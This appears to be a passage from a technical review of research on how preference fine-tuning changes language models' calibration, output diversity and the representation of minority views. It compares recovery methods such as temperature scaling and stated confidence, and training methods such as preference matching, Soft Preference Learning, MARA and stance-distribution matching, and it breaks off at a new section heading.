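Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried adjusting the temperature of models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models looked very badly calibrated at first, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

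The formula for the penalised optimum shows when changing the sampling temperature can recover the reference distribution. If raters favour familiar text and have no other preference between the answers, the optimum is the reference distribution raised to a power above 1, and a temperature equal to that power reverses the change exactly. With a power of 2.5, for example, training turns a 60:40 split into 73:27, and a temperature of 2.5 turns it back. But if raters reward answers for reasons unrelated to their reference probabilities, training can make the less probable of two answers the more probable one, which no temperature can undo.

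A low expected calibration error (ECE) after such a correction can also be misleading. If a tuned model is equally confident in every answer, lowering that confidence to its average accuracy brings the ECE to zero, but the confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This objection applies less to the result of Kadavath and colleagues, because they checked calibration at many levels of confidence and used the same temperature for all three evaluations.

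Later results depend on how researchers choose the temperature. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to multiple-choice questions with known answers, which reduced the ECE from 0.108 to 0.015 for a tuned Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.167 to 0.023 for a tuned Qwen2.5-14B. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fitted one temperature to all the tokens in a set of general instructions and responses. Few of those tokens carry the answer to a question, and the temperature helped much less.

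Xie and colleagues then added a small network that uses the model's internal activity to set a separate temperature for each token. They trained it on the same general responses, rewarding high confidence where the model's top-ranked token was right and evenly spread probability where it was wrong. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The last two columns are Brier scores, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. The final column is the score from using the model's average accuracy as the confidence for every question.

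| Test | ECE, no correction | ECE, one temperature | ECE, temperature per token | Brier score, temperature per token | Brier score, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.227 | 0.249 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 | 0.264 | 0.218 |

The added network learned from unrelated instructions, so any information it recovered about particular exam or trivia questions must have come from the chat model itself. It recovered only a modest amount. The corrected confidence was only slightly better than a constant on MMLU and TriviaQA, and worse than a constant on TruthfulQA. Most of the fall in ECE therefore came from lowering the model's confidence overall, not from identifying which answers were likely to be wrong.

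### Asking for confidence in words

A user can also ask a model how sure it is. Tian and colleagues asked several assistants for either one answer with a probability that it was correct, or four guesses with a probability for each. When a model gave four guesses, they used the one the model rated most likely. They compared these stated probabilities with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. The table shows the ECE for two of the models.

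| Model | Questions | Share of samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | Science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Trivia | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Science | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

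The researchers had models consider several answers before judging one because this reduces overconfidence in people, and it did so in models too. Reasoning step by step before stating a confidence did not help.

Llama's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but on trivia and science it did worse on a second measure, the accuracy of the remaining answers as researchers discard the least confident ones. This measure also depends on how many answers are right to begin with, which can change with the prompt. The chat model had apparently become better at stating a plausible level of confidence, but not at identifying its mistakes.

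Asking tuned models to state their confidence has not worked reliably on newer open models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU. Using stated confidence lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of a tuned Llama-3-70B from 0.129 to 0.112, but raised it slightly for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B and from 0.162 to 0.272 for Yi-1.5-34B.

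Stated confidence is limited evidence about the original distribution, even where it works. A model could learn from ordinary text that questions about obscure dates are hard, and state 60% confidence for that reason, even after its own probabilities for the date had become useless. A good result shows that the model can give a sensible confidence on request, but the probabilities behind its answers may not have survived.

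### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed that raters' preference for familiar text narrows a model's output, also proposed a workaround called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks the model for several responses and the probability of each, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee. If a model always tells the same joke when asked for one, this request makes it produce four others.

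Asking for probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many possible answers and measured what share of those answers the model produced. With up to 100 answers per question, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 78% with GPT-4o. Simply asking for all the answers covered 92% and 93%, respectively. When both requests used the same prompt format, asking for probabilities raised coverage by one to six percentage points in three comparisons and lowered it by six in the fourth. These questions have a definite set of answers, so the result may not hold for jokes or stories.

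Neither kind of prompt supplies any answers, so the answers must come from the model's weights. For these questions, tuned models can still produce much of the variety missing from single replies when asked for it. The probabilities they write are harder to interpret because they are also generated text. A "0.35" beside a joke need not match the probability the base model would have given that joke. Lists also differ from independent draws. West and Potts found that tuned models avoided repeats when asked for ten random numbers.

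### Switching off the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether written reasoning made the Olmo 3 Think models' answers so alike. They inserted an empty block where the reasoning would normally go, so that the models went straight to the answer.

Variety of meaning did not recover after any of the three training stages. The largest gains in diversity were 0.046 on stories and 0.025 on the instruction-following test IFEval, each less than a fifth of what the model had lost since the base model. Accuracy fell by 18% on grade-school maths and by 32% on both geometry and the programming test HumanEval. Answers to the maths tasks contradicted one another more often, but the researchers attribute this to a greater variety of wrong answers.

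Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the weights and that changes at inference time alone cannot address it. The first claim is well supported for this kind of model, since the Instruct models, which never write out reasoning, were about as narrow. The second goes further than the experiment, which tried only one such change, switching off the reasoning. The model was still asked for a single answer, and asking for a list might have found alternatives that this test missed.

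### Retraining on a related task

If changing the prompt or temperature fails to recover an ability, brief training may show whether it is still easy to restore. Dierking and colleagues started from Llama-3.1 models that, after one-sided SFT, could barely take the other side or recognise which answer belonged to it. They trained these models to match each of two answers to the principle it expressed, using the original training questions and both sides' principles. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on questions outside the training set. The models mostly kept their one-sided default, so the additional training did not simply reverse the earlier training.

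A question counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer for both sides, so guessing would score about 25%. The near-zero starting score means the model almost always chose the same answer whichever principle the prompt described. This suggests a strong bias hiding what the model knew more than a lack of knowledge, and a few updates could plausibly correct such a bias.

However, the new examples also showed which answers express which principles, and the researchers note that their recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts. Part of the improvement may have carried over from one task to the other without restoring lost information. Giving the same brief training to a model that had never been steerable would show how much the examples can teach on their own.

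Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, used training data much further from the ability they hoped to improve. They trained 12 released models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests such as picking a random number from a bell curve with a stated mean and width. In one version, they trained the models to match the correct probability of every next token. In the other, they trained them on numbers drawn from the requested distribution, using the ordinary log loss. Both versions changed only a small set of added weights.

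On 12 types of distribution that were not in the training data, retraining typically reduced the distance between the requested distribution and the models' numbers to between a quarter and a half of its previous value. Even when the researchers chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original model beat the retrained ones only for the smallest Qwen3. A higher temperature spreads probability over all outputs, including ones that aren't numbers, whereas the task requires moving it to particular values.

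The models' responses also became more varied in other tasks. The table shows four of the twelve models before and after training with full target probabilities. The first measure is the share of different answers among 100 replies to requests such as "name a city". The second is the utility score from NoveltyBench, which rewards responses for being good and different from earlier ones. The third is perplexity on text from many sources.

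| Model | Different answers | NoveltyBench utility | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11% → 49% | 3.39 → 4.10 | 9.8 → 9.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6% → 40% | 2.27 → 2.86 | 25.9 → 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36% → 19% | 3.39 → 3.13 | 12.0 → 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% → 73% | 3.79 → 2.18 | 103.7 → 100.0 |

The share of different answers rose significantly in eight of the twelve models and fell in the smallest Qwen3 and both Llamas. GPT-OSS gave more varied but less useful responses. Most models also got worse at arithmetic word problems, perhaps because they had been trained to give short answers without reasoning.

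This is some of the best evidence that tuned models retain variety they don't express. After training only on numbers, Qwen3-14B named many more cities and animals, so those names must already have been in its weights. The random numbers also contained no information about news or web pages, yet perplexity on such text held steady or improved for 11 of the 12 models, probably because their predictions became less overconfident. But the training did teach the models to spread out their answers in general. Baldelli and colleagues did not compare the results with the pretrained base models, so the new spread may be wider or narrower than the one that post-training removed.

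### Training on human behaviour

Some of the largest improvements come from training that itself supplies much of the missing information. Centaur was trained on Psych-101, an earlier collection of psychology experiments less than a third the size of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data and found an average improvement in predicting people's responses of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The losses they had measured from ordinary post-training were between 0.07 and 0.14.

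A tuned model could have relearned human behaviour from the millions of recorded choices, so this improvement does not show that it had kept that knowledge. To attribute the improvement to surviving information, researchers would need to train a base model and its tuned version on the same data and compare how quickly each improved.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B on 649,394 examples from economic games, personality questionnaires and research articles. This improved the models' predictions of how answers are distributed across a population by 46% to 63%, but improved their predictions of individuals' answers by only 4% to 12%. One explanation is that a model can match a population by learning only how common each response is, but to predict a person's choice it must connect the choice to that person's traits and history.

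This makes the spread of human responses relatively easy to restore, so restoring it is weak evidence that a model has recovered the lost information. In the same benchmark, the leading general-purpose models reproduced 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of human responses. Centaur reproduced 93% but ranked 18th of 20 models at predicting individuals.

### Retraining with the base model as a control

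Training the base model on the same data controls for what the new data supply. Li and colleagues did this for text prediction. They further trained base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo on text from each of nine collections, then measured perplexity on other text from the same collection. The RLHF versions still had higher perplexity, even on instructions and chatbot conversations, which resemble what post-training prepared them for.

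If tuning had only suppressed what the models had learned about Wikipedia or news text, further training on such text should have restored most of it. The remaining gap is therefore evidence of a deeper loss. The researchers conclude that the ability is at least not trivial to recover, but they don't claim it is gone. A tuned model starts further from the target, so the same amount of training might still leave a gap even if all the information were intact. A more decisive experiment would track the gap as training continues. If it closed after training on a tiny fraction of the amount of text used in pretraining, the tuned model must have kept most of the information.

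The survey training by Suh and colleagues had the same design, but the chat model nearly caught up on only one of the two surveys. How much information survives may therefore vary by subject as well as by kind of loss.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also look for information in a model's internal activity without retraining it. Li and colleagues did this with the linear predictors, or probes, they used to look for signs of planning. They fitted the probes to 100,000 tokens from each of two datasets, using layer 28 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B. They also ran each model on text the other had generated. The base model's activity was more useful for predicting the tuned model's text than the tuned model's activity was for predicting the base model's text.

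Li and colleagues suggest that the tuned model may contain only a subset of the base model's information. That would explain the asymmetry, but so could the repetitiveness of the tuned model's text, even if no information had been lost. Applying both probes to the same human text would remove the difference in repetitiveness.

Luo et al. (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with its tuned version layer by layer. They converted the activity at each layer into probabilities for the options of an MMLU question, as if that layer were the last. When the two models chose the same answer, these probabilities stayed similar through most of the network, and the tuned model mainly ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, the probabilities diverged sharply at one of the middle layers.

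This would explain why a temperature repairs some errors and not others. A temperature can reduce confidence that is inflated at the end of the process, but it can't reverse an earlier change in which answer the model favours. Some of the contrast is to be expected, though, because two models that agree on a question at the last layer are likely to be similar shortly before it. The similarity in the earliest layers is also weak evidence that the tuned model preserved anything, since it's possible that neither model has begun to favour an answer by then.

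### Borrowing confidence from a base model

When the base model is available, its confidence can be used to correct the tuned model's. Luo and colleagues (2025) have both models answer a set of questions, without needing to know the correct answers. They keep only the questions on which the two models agree, then choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's on those questions.

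If the temperature were also fitted to cases where the two models disagree, the tuned model would become underconfident. Suppose the tuned model gives A a higher probability than B, but the base model gives A only 30%. No temperature can lower the tuned model's probability for A below 50%, so the closest match is an even split, which requires an infinite temperature. But the tuned model's answer may well be correct, since post-training often improves accuracy.

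The researchers tested the method on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, with three tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. After SFT alone, the ECE was 0.149, and the correction reduced it to 0.046. After SFT and DPO, it was 0.251, and the correction reduced it to 0.054. DPO therefore added about 0.10 to the error, and less than 0.01 of that remained after correction. Adding reinforcement learning on checkable answers made almost no difference to the ECE before or after correction. On these questions, nearly all the extra miscalibration from DPO was general overconfidence that the method could remove with a single number.

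The method also works with an unrelated base model. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070 when the guide was Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller model from another developer. It fell to 0.078 with Qwen2.5-7B and to 0.080 with Llama-3-8B.

These results do not show that GPT-4o had kept its original calibration. Gemma shares no weights with GPT-4o, so it can't contain a record of which questions GPT-4o's base model was uncertain about. Gemma supplied an estimate of how hard the questions were, and the correction used it to lower GPT-4o's confidence by a suitable amount. The same procedure could give a low ECE to a model whose confidence was the same for every answer and therefore gave no information about which ones were wrong.

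A different test in the same paper gives better evidence that tuned models retain some information about their own errors. Luo and colleagues accepted only answers whose confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.55 to 0.95. After correction, the accepted answers were more accurate than before at every threshold, and the improvement grew as the threshold rose. The correction used the base model only to set the temperature, so which answers were accepted depended on differences in the tuned models' own probabilities. If those differences had been unrelated to correctness, stricter selection would not have made the accepted answers more accurate.

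## Training trials aimed at diversity and minority views

Researchers have tried changing preference fine-tuning itself so that less is lost, as well as applying recovery methods afterwards. The penalised optimum depends on the regulariser, the reward and the reference model, and each method below changes at least one of these or the comparisons used for training. Most trials aim for varied responses in general. Keeping minority views is a narrower aim, and a method can achieve either without the other.

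### Replacing the KL penalty with entropy

Xiao and colleagues looked for a regulariser that would make a model reproduce the raters' proportions. In the Bradley–Terry model, this means that π(y) must be proportional to exp r(y), so that an 80:20 preference produces an 80:20 split whatever the reference model. Suppose training maximises the average of r(y) + R(π(y)), where R is an unknown function. At the optimum, r plus the derivative of π·R(π) must be the same for every response. Proportional shares also require r to equal log π plus a constant. Both conditions hold only if

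R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π,

where the two constants have no effect on the optimum. The method, called preference matching, therefore replaces the KL penalty with an entropy term whose weight is exactly 1.

In the first trials, the small model OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344 after preference matching, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF, and its responses did not read like natural language. The likely reason is that nearly all possible responses are gibberish. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. Even if a sensible response had a reward 100 points higher than any given nonsensical one, it would be only 10⁴³ times as likely, so gibberish would still be more likely overall.

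Xiao and colleagues therefore added a probability threshold. Responses with a probability above the threshold under the reference model get the entropy term, and the rest get the usual KL penalty. The optimum is proportional to exp r(y) above the threshold and to π_ref(y) · exp r(y) below it, so a threshold of 1 is equivalent to standard RLHF. They tested thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. Hardly any complete response of normal length has a probability that high, so they presumably applied the threshold to single tokens, but their proof is for whole responses and does not cover that case.

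They trained Llama-2-7B on Bai and colleagues' comparisons. To measure how closely the model's probabilities matched the reward model's preferences, they drew two responses to each test prompt, rescaled the model's probabilities for the two so that they added up to 1, and computed the KL divergence from the reward model's preference between them. The table gives the results at β = 1.

| Training | Divergence from reward model | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
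|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |

The best setting reduced the divergence by 29%, to 1.57, but the match was still poor. A model would get the same score if it always gave a response that the reward model preferred only 21% of the time. For standard RLHF, the equivalent figure is 11%. A model that chose each response in a pair half the time would score 0.51, even if the reward model's preferences were 90:10.

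Some of the improvement may come from response length rather than preferences, because length strongly affects the probability of a whole response. The new models' responses were more than twice as long and seem to have reached a limit of about 256 tokens. If nearly all responses have the same length, their probabilities become more similar, and the divergence can fall without any change in the opinions the responses express.

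Entropy also fell, although the method is supposed to raise it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on responses that were already likely. But the figures are presumably averages per token, so a response of 254 tokens at 0.79 has more total entropy than one of 108 tokens at 1.05. The trial therefore doesn't show whether responses to the same prompt became more varied.

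### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, keeps the reference model but splits the KL penalty, with weight α on the entropy and β on the cross-entropy. For a pair in which the rater chose A over B, the DPO loss becomes

−log σ( α log( π(A)/π(B) ) − β log( π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ) ),

which is ordinary DPO when α = β. At the optimum, the model's odds are the raters' odds to the power 1/α times the reference odds to the power β/α. The table applies this to an 80:20 preference with β fixed at 0.1.

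| Entropy weight α | Reference model even | Reference model 90:10 for the majority's choice | Reference model 90:10 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 96% | 91% |
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 76% |

Proportional representation requires α = 1, because only that value leaves the raters' 4 to 1 odds unchanged. A larger α flattens the odds, and with an even reference model, α = 2 would give a 67:33 split.

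Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B assistant on the same comparisons with α between 0.1 and 1.1. They used three measures of quality, including a benchmark of user requests and the score from a separate reward model, and three of diversity, including how far responses contradicted one another. As α rose, diversity generally rose and quality eventually fell. The trade-off was better than with DPO at a higher sampling temperature for all nine pairs of quality and diversity measures, and better than with other common sampling methods for six of them.

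In one test, the models wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same relationship to the patient. Raising its sampling temperature to 1.4 increased variety but also produced many strings that weren't words. Soft Preference Learning with α = 0.2 increased variety by a similar amount with far less damage.

A second trial used maths problems, with up to 128 attempts at each. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO when both had 128 attempts, and matched DPO's result with only 84. It did worse with one attempt, as expected of a model that spreads its probability over more approaches. Models trained with Soft Preference Learning were also better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

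The maths result is weak evidence that the method protects minority views. The comparison with the best reported results used an α of 0.12, and at that value an 80:20 preference still becomes about 100,000 to 1. A small increase in α can bring back alternatives that raters consider nearly as good while leaving the answer preferred by a substantial minority extremely rare.

### Why quality fell before the split became proportional

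Slocum and colleagues found the best balance between diversity and performance at values of α between the standard setting and 1. They suggest noise in the comparisons as one reason. Two other reasons follow from the formula and would apply even if raters made no mistakes.

First, giving each pair of responses probabilities in proportion to raters' preferences doesn't guarantee good responses overall. Suppose one excellent response competes with a hundred mediocre ones, and 95% of raters prefer it to any of them. If the reference model gives every response equal probability and α = 1, the excellent response is 19 times as likely as each of the others but has 16% of the total probability. At α = 0.2, it has 99.996%. The quality of a typical sample depends on how likely the excellent response is relative to all the mediocre ones combined, but raters only compared it with them one at a time.

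Second, β stayed at 0.1 in the main trials, so raising α to 1 also cut the exponent on the reference model from 1 to 0.1. If the reference model makes one response a million times less likely than another, an exponent of 0.1 reduces that to a factor of four. The exact optimum would then be mostly gibberish unless the reward model penalised gibberish extremely heavily. Slocum and colleagues' models never produced mostly gibberish, even at the highest settings, so they were probably far from that optimum.

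Raising β together with α would keep the text fluent, but at α = β = 1 the reference model's full bias returns. GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that an entropy term with a small weight doesn't prevent collapse.

### Equal probability for every good response

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which GX-Chen and colleagues propose, leaves the KL penalty alone and changes the reward. The developer sets a threshold for a good response. The program then picks an anchor z, the good response with the highest probability under the reference model, and gives every good response y the reward

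R(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).

Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the formula for the penalised optimum, the term −β log π_ref(y) cancels the factor π_ref(y), so every good response has the same weight, π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β). In the earlier maths example, standard training left a 90:10 split between a common method and a rare one, but MARA's optimum is 50:50 if there is one response for each method.

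In practice, the program applies the formula to the responses in each training batch, so it can raise the probability of a rare method only after the model has produced it. This limitation was not an obstacle in the test with random 1s and 2s. Ordinary training nearly always collapsed to a single number, while many runs with MARA ended close to an even split and followed the required format just as well.

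A more realistic trial used Qwen3-1.7B, conversations from real chatbot users and a reward model. GRPO and RLOO are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The second reward in the table comes from a different reward model on test prompts. The last two columns give how much the responses vary in meaning, measured with sentence vectors, and the average number of distinct responses.

| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of meaning | Distinct responses |
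|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA earned nearly as much training reward as RLOO, the algorithm it was built on, and more test reward. It also produced more distinct responses, though with the reverse KL penalty the difference was well within the margin of error. With every method, including MARA, responses varied less in meaning than the starting model's.

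The researchers also applied MARA to a model that proposes drug molecules. In one task, it found 6,834 different molecules above a quality threshold, against 6,569 for the standard method. But those molecules covered fewer broad structural groups, 59 against 67. When every good response gets an equal share of the probability, a kind of response with many slight variations gets more in total than a kind with few.

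### Filtering and matching the result

A simpler target keeps the reference model's distribution and removes only the wrong answers. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. If a program can check answers, the target is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) if y is correct, and 0 otherwise.

For the two maths methods this gives 90:10, the same split as standard training with a small β. In theory, then, filtering keeps no more variety than the penalised optimum. Its possible advantage is that training may come closer to the target.

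The advantage depends on how training measures the remaining mismatch between the model and the target. Suppose the target uses the rare method in one answer in ten, but the model uses it in only one in 10,000. The model's reverse KL divergence from the target, which reinforcement learning reduces, is 0.10. The forward KL divergence is 0.60, so training that reduces forward KL pushes the model much harder to use the rare method again. GX-Chen and colleagues note that minimising forward KL amounts to SFT on samples from the target, which is roughly what developers do when they keep a model's correct answers and train on them.

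Training on forward KL divergence gives a model less incentive to avoid mistakes than training on reverse KL does. A model that matches the target's 90:10 split but gives wrong answers 10% of the time has a forward KL divergence of only 0.11, while its reverse KL divergence is infinite. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences between the two, so a developer can choose a balance between accuracy on each attempt and coverage over many attempts. Their method covered more of a set of theorem-proving problems than earlier methods did.

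Filtering on correctness also keeps small differences from compounding, as they do when raters select repeatedly. Every correct answer passes, so repeating the check doesn't favour one correct answer over another, apart from sampling noise. But questions of taste or politics have no such check. A filter based on approval would need a cutoff, and a view most raters disliked could fall below it and disappear.

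### Choosing rare responses as winners

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only the pairs used for training. For each prompt, the program samples several responses and scores them for quality and rarity. It takes the rarest of the good responses as the winner and the most common of the poor ones as the loser, then trains on the pair with the DPO loss. Ordinary selection would take the best response as the winner even if the model already produced it most of the time. The researchers tested the method on creating fictional characters and writing stories, and reported more variety at similar quality.

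The method has no fixed optimum, because which responses are rare changes as the model learns. Its effect resembles a bonus for rarity. If a good response gained w in reward for each unit by which its log-probability under the reference model was lower, the optimum among equally good responses would be proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 − w/β).

This is the formula for typicality bias with the sign reversed. At w = β, the exponent is zero and all good responses are equally likely, which is the same adjustment MARA makes. When w is greater than β, rare responses become more likely than common ones. Diverse Preference Optimization doesn't set w directly, so a developer has to adjust the selection rule or the length of training by trial and error. With a fixed set of pairs, long training could turn a formerly rare response into the most likely one. Drawing fresh pairs from the current model would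 counteract this.

Rarity is also an unreliable sign of a minority view. The rarest good response to "Please suggest a drink" could recommend tea, but it could equally recommend coffee in odd wording.

### Fixing the share of each view

Dierking and colleagues propose to control the views directly. The developer specifies a target q, such as 80% of responses for one side of a question and 20% for the other. If p is the model's own distribution over views, the objective becomes

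E r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − γ · KL(p ‖ q),

where γ is the weight of the new penalty. (They write both weights as inverses.) At the optimum, the share of view s is

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β+γ)) · q(s)^(γ/(β+γ)),

where p_RLHF(s) is the share that standard RLHF would give it. Within each view, the relative probabilities of the responses are the same as in standard RLHF.

With an 80:20 preference, an even reference model, β = 0.1 and a target of 80:20, standard RLHF would give the majority view 99.9999% of the responses. The majority share falls to 93% with γ = 1 and to 82% with γ = 10. If γ stays at 1 and β, the weight on the ordinary penalty, shrinks towards zero, the majority share rises only to 94%, so the minority view still gets about 6% of the responses.

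The new penalty counts views, so the number of ways to word each view doesn't matter. Preference matching and MARA count texts instead. If there is one good way to recommend coffee and ten equally good ways to recommend tea, both methods would recommend tea 91% of the time, whatever people prefer to drink. The method of Dierking and colleagues protects minority views but not output diversity within them. If standard RLHF would almost always use the same sentence to recommend tea, their model would use that sentence whenever it recommended tea.

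They tested a practical version, stance-distribution matching, in two training runs that started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after SFT. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural-value dimension and set a target distribution of ratings for a second dimension. A language model judged which prompts concerned the second dimension and rated the responses to them from 1 to 7, with 4 for a balanced or neutral answer. Both target distributions were symmetrical and gave no weight to a rating of 4.

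| Rewarded side | Default answers on that side | Dimension with a target | Divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement and competition | 43% → 97% | Attitude to hierarchy | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Enjoyment over restraint | 82% → 91% | Individualism or collectivism | 1.12 → 0.67 |

In both runs, the model learned the rewarded side and moved closer to the target on the other dimension. In the second run, most of the gain came from neutral answers falling from 24% to 14%. Many questions about individualism also involved enjoyment, so the reward pulled the answers away from the target.

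These results are very preliminary. Dierking and colleagues compared each model with its starting point, not with a run that lacked the new penalty, so the size of the penalty's effect is unknown. The same judge supplied the training signal and measured the improvement. They didn't report a general test of quality, though there was one sign of damage. When the models were asked to reply with only the letter A or B, the probability they put on those letters fell from 97% to 82% in the first run and from 89% to 57% in the second.

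The trained version also solves an easier problem than the formula describes. Estimating the mix of views for each prompt would take many samples, so the program pools ratings across all relevant prompts. A model could meet a 50:50 target by always taking the individualist side on questions about school and the collectivist side on questions about family. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural because it produces the right proportions overall without requiring different replies to the same request. However, their proofs don't cover the pooled target, and with such a model, someone who holds the minority view on schools would still never see that view by default.

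### Mistakes in the raters' proportions

A model that matches raters' proportions also matches their errors. If 20% of raters choose the wrong date for a battle, the model will give that date 20% of the time. Xiao and colleagues reply that proportions need to match only for prompts without a single correct answer. This answers the objection in principle, but it requires a way to identify those prompts. A single entropy weight can't distinguish them, because any setting that suppresses an error made by 20% of raters also suppresses a minority view held by 20%. A judge of relevance like the one in stance-distribution matching could, though many political questions mix facts with values.

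The reward model may also get the proportions wrong. In the runs where Dierking and colleagues reversed 25% of the verdicts, a reward difference of 1.10 would have represented the 75:25 split. Typical differences were between 0.03 and 0.26, so preference matching would have produced splits between 51:49 and 56:44. The researchers trained these reward models only briefly, and an overfitted one could instead make the splits too lopsided. An entropy weight of 1 reproduces the raters' proportions only if the rewards are on the right scale.

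### Who chooses the target

Every training objective leads to some distribution of political views, even if no one wrote it down. This is a reply to critics who could object that a developer has no business deciding how often each view should appear. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. The table shows the optimal distribution under several methods, assuming one response for each policy, a reference model that gives each response equal probability, and rewards that match the survey shares.

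| Method | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Lower taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, β = 0.1 | 99.996% | 0.004% | 0.0002% | 0.000004% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.5 | 81% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Preference matching | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| MARA, if all four count as good | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

None of these rows is neutral. The third depends on whom the developer surveys, and the fourth gives a view held by 10% of people the same share as one held by 55%. An explicit target at least lets others see the choice and dispute it, though they can easily overlook a questionable one. For example, the targets in the stance-distribution trials gave no weight to balanced answers, which discouraged the kind of reply many people would want from an assistant on a contested subject.

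### A varied default and a steerable model

Even a model that gives each view exactly as often as people hold it is of limited use to someone who asks a question once. Suppose 80% of users hold one view and 20% another. A model that always gives the majority view suits 80% of them. One that picks answers at random in those proportions suits only 68%, because it often gives people the other side's answer. A model that gives the view each user asks for could suit everyone. Dierking and colleagues therefore accept a narrow default if users can override it, as when an assistant suggests a recipe with meat but changes it on learning that the user is vegan.

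A varied default is still useful because people can't ask for a view they have never heard of. Slocum and colleagues worry that a model that nearly always gives the majority's opinion will reinforce that opinion as more people rely on such models for information. Varied defaults address that concern, but they don't ensure a model will follow an instruction to take a particular side.

In Dierking and colleagues' one-sided RLHF runs, models trained with a strong penalty (β = 0.1) moved less towards the rewarded side when answering in their own words than models trained with a very weak one (β = 0.001). But they lost more steerability, falling from 6.3 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with a fall to 5.4 under the weak penalty. These scores are rough because the judge rejected about a third of the answers at both settings as malformed, but they suggest that limiting the change in a model's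 default is not enough to keep it steerable. Dierking and colleagues have not yet tested whether stance-distribution matching preserves steerability, or tried combining it with the brief training on recognising each side's answers that restored steerability in their earlier experiment.

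## Training trials aimed at calibration and text prediction

Researchers can measure calibration by comparing a model's confidence with an answer key, and text prediction by comparing its predictions with the words people wrote. Minority views have no such external standard, so someone has to decide how often each view should appear. Some trials use these standards by bringing the log loss back into training, on either exam answers or ordinary text. Others change the reward or the penalty.

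### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

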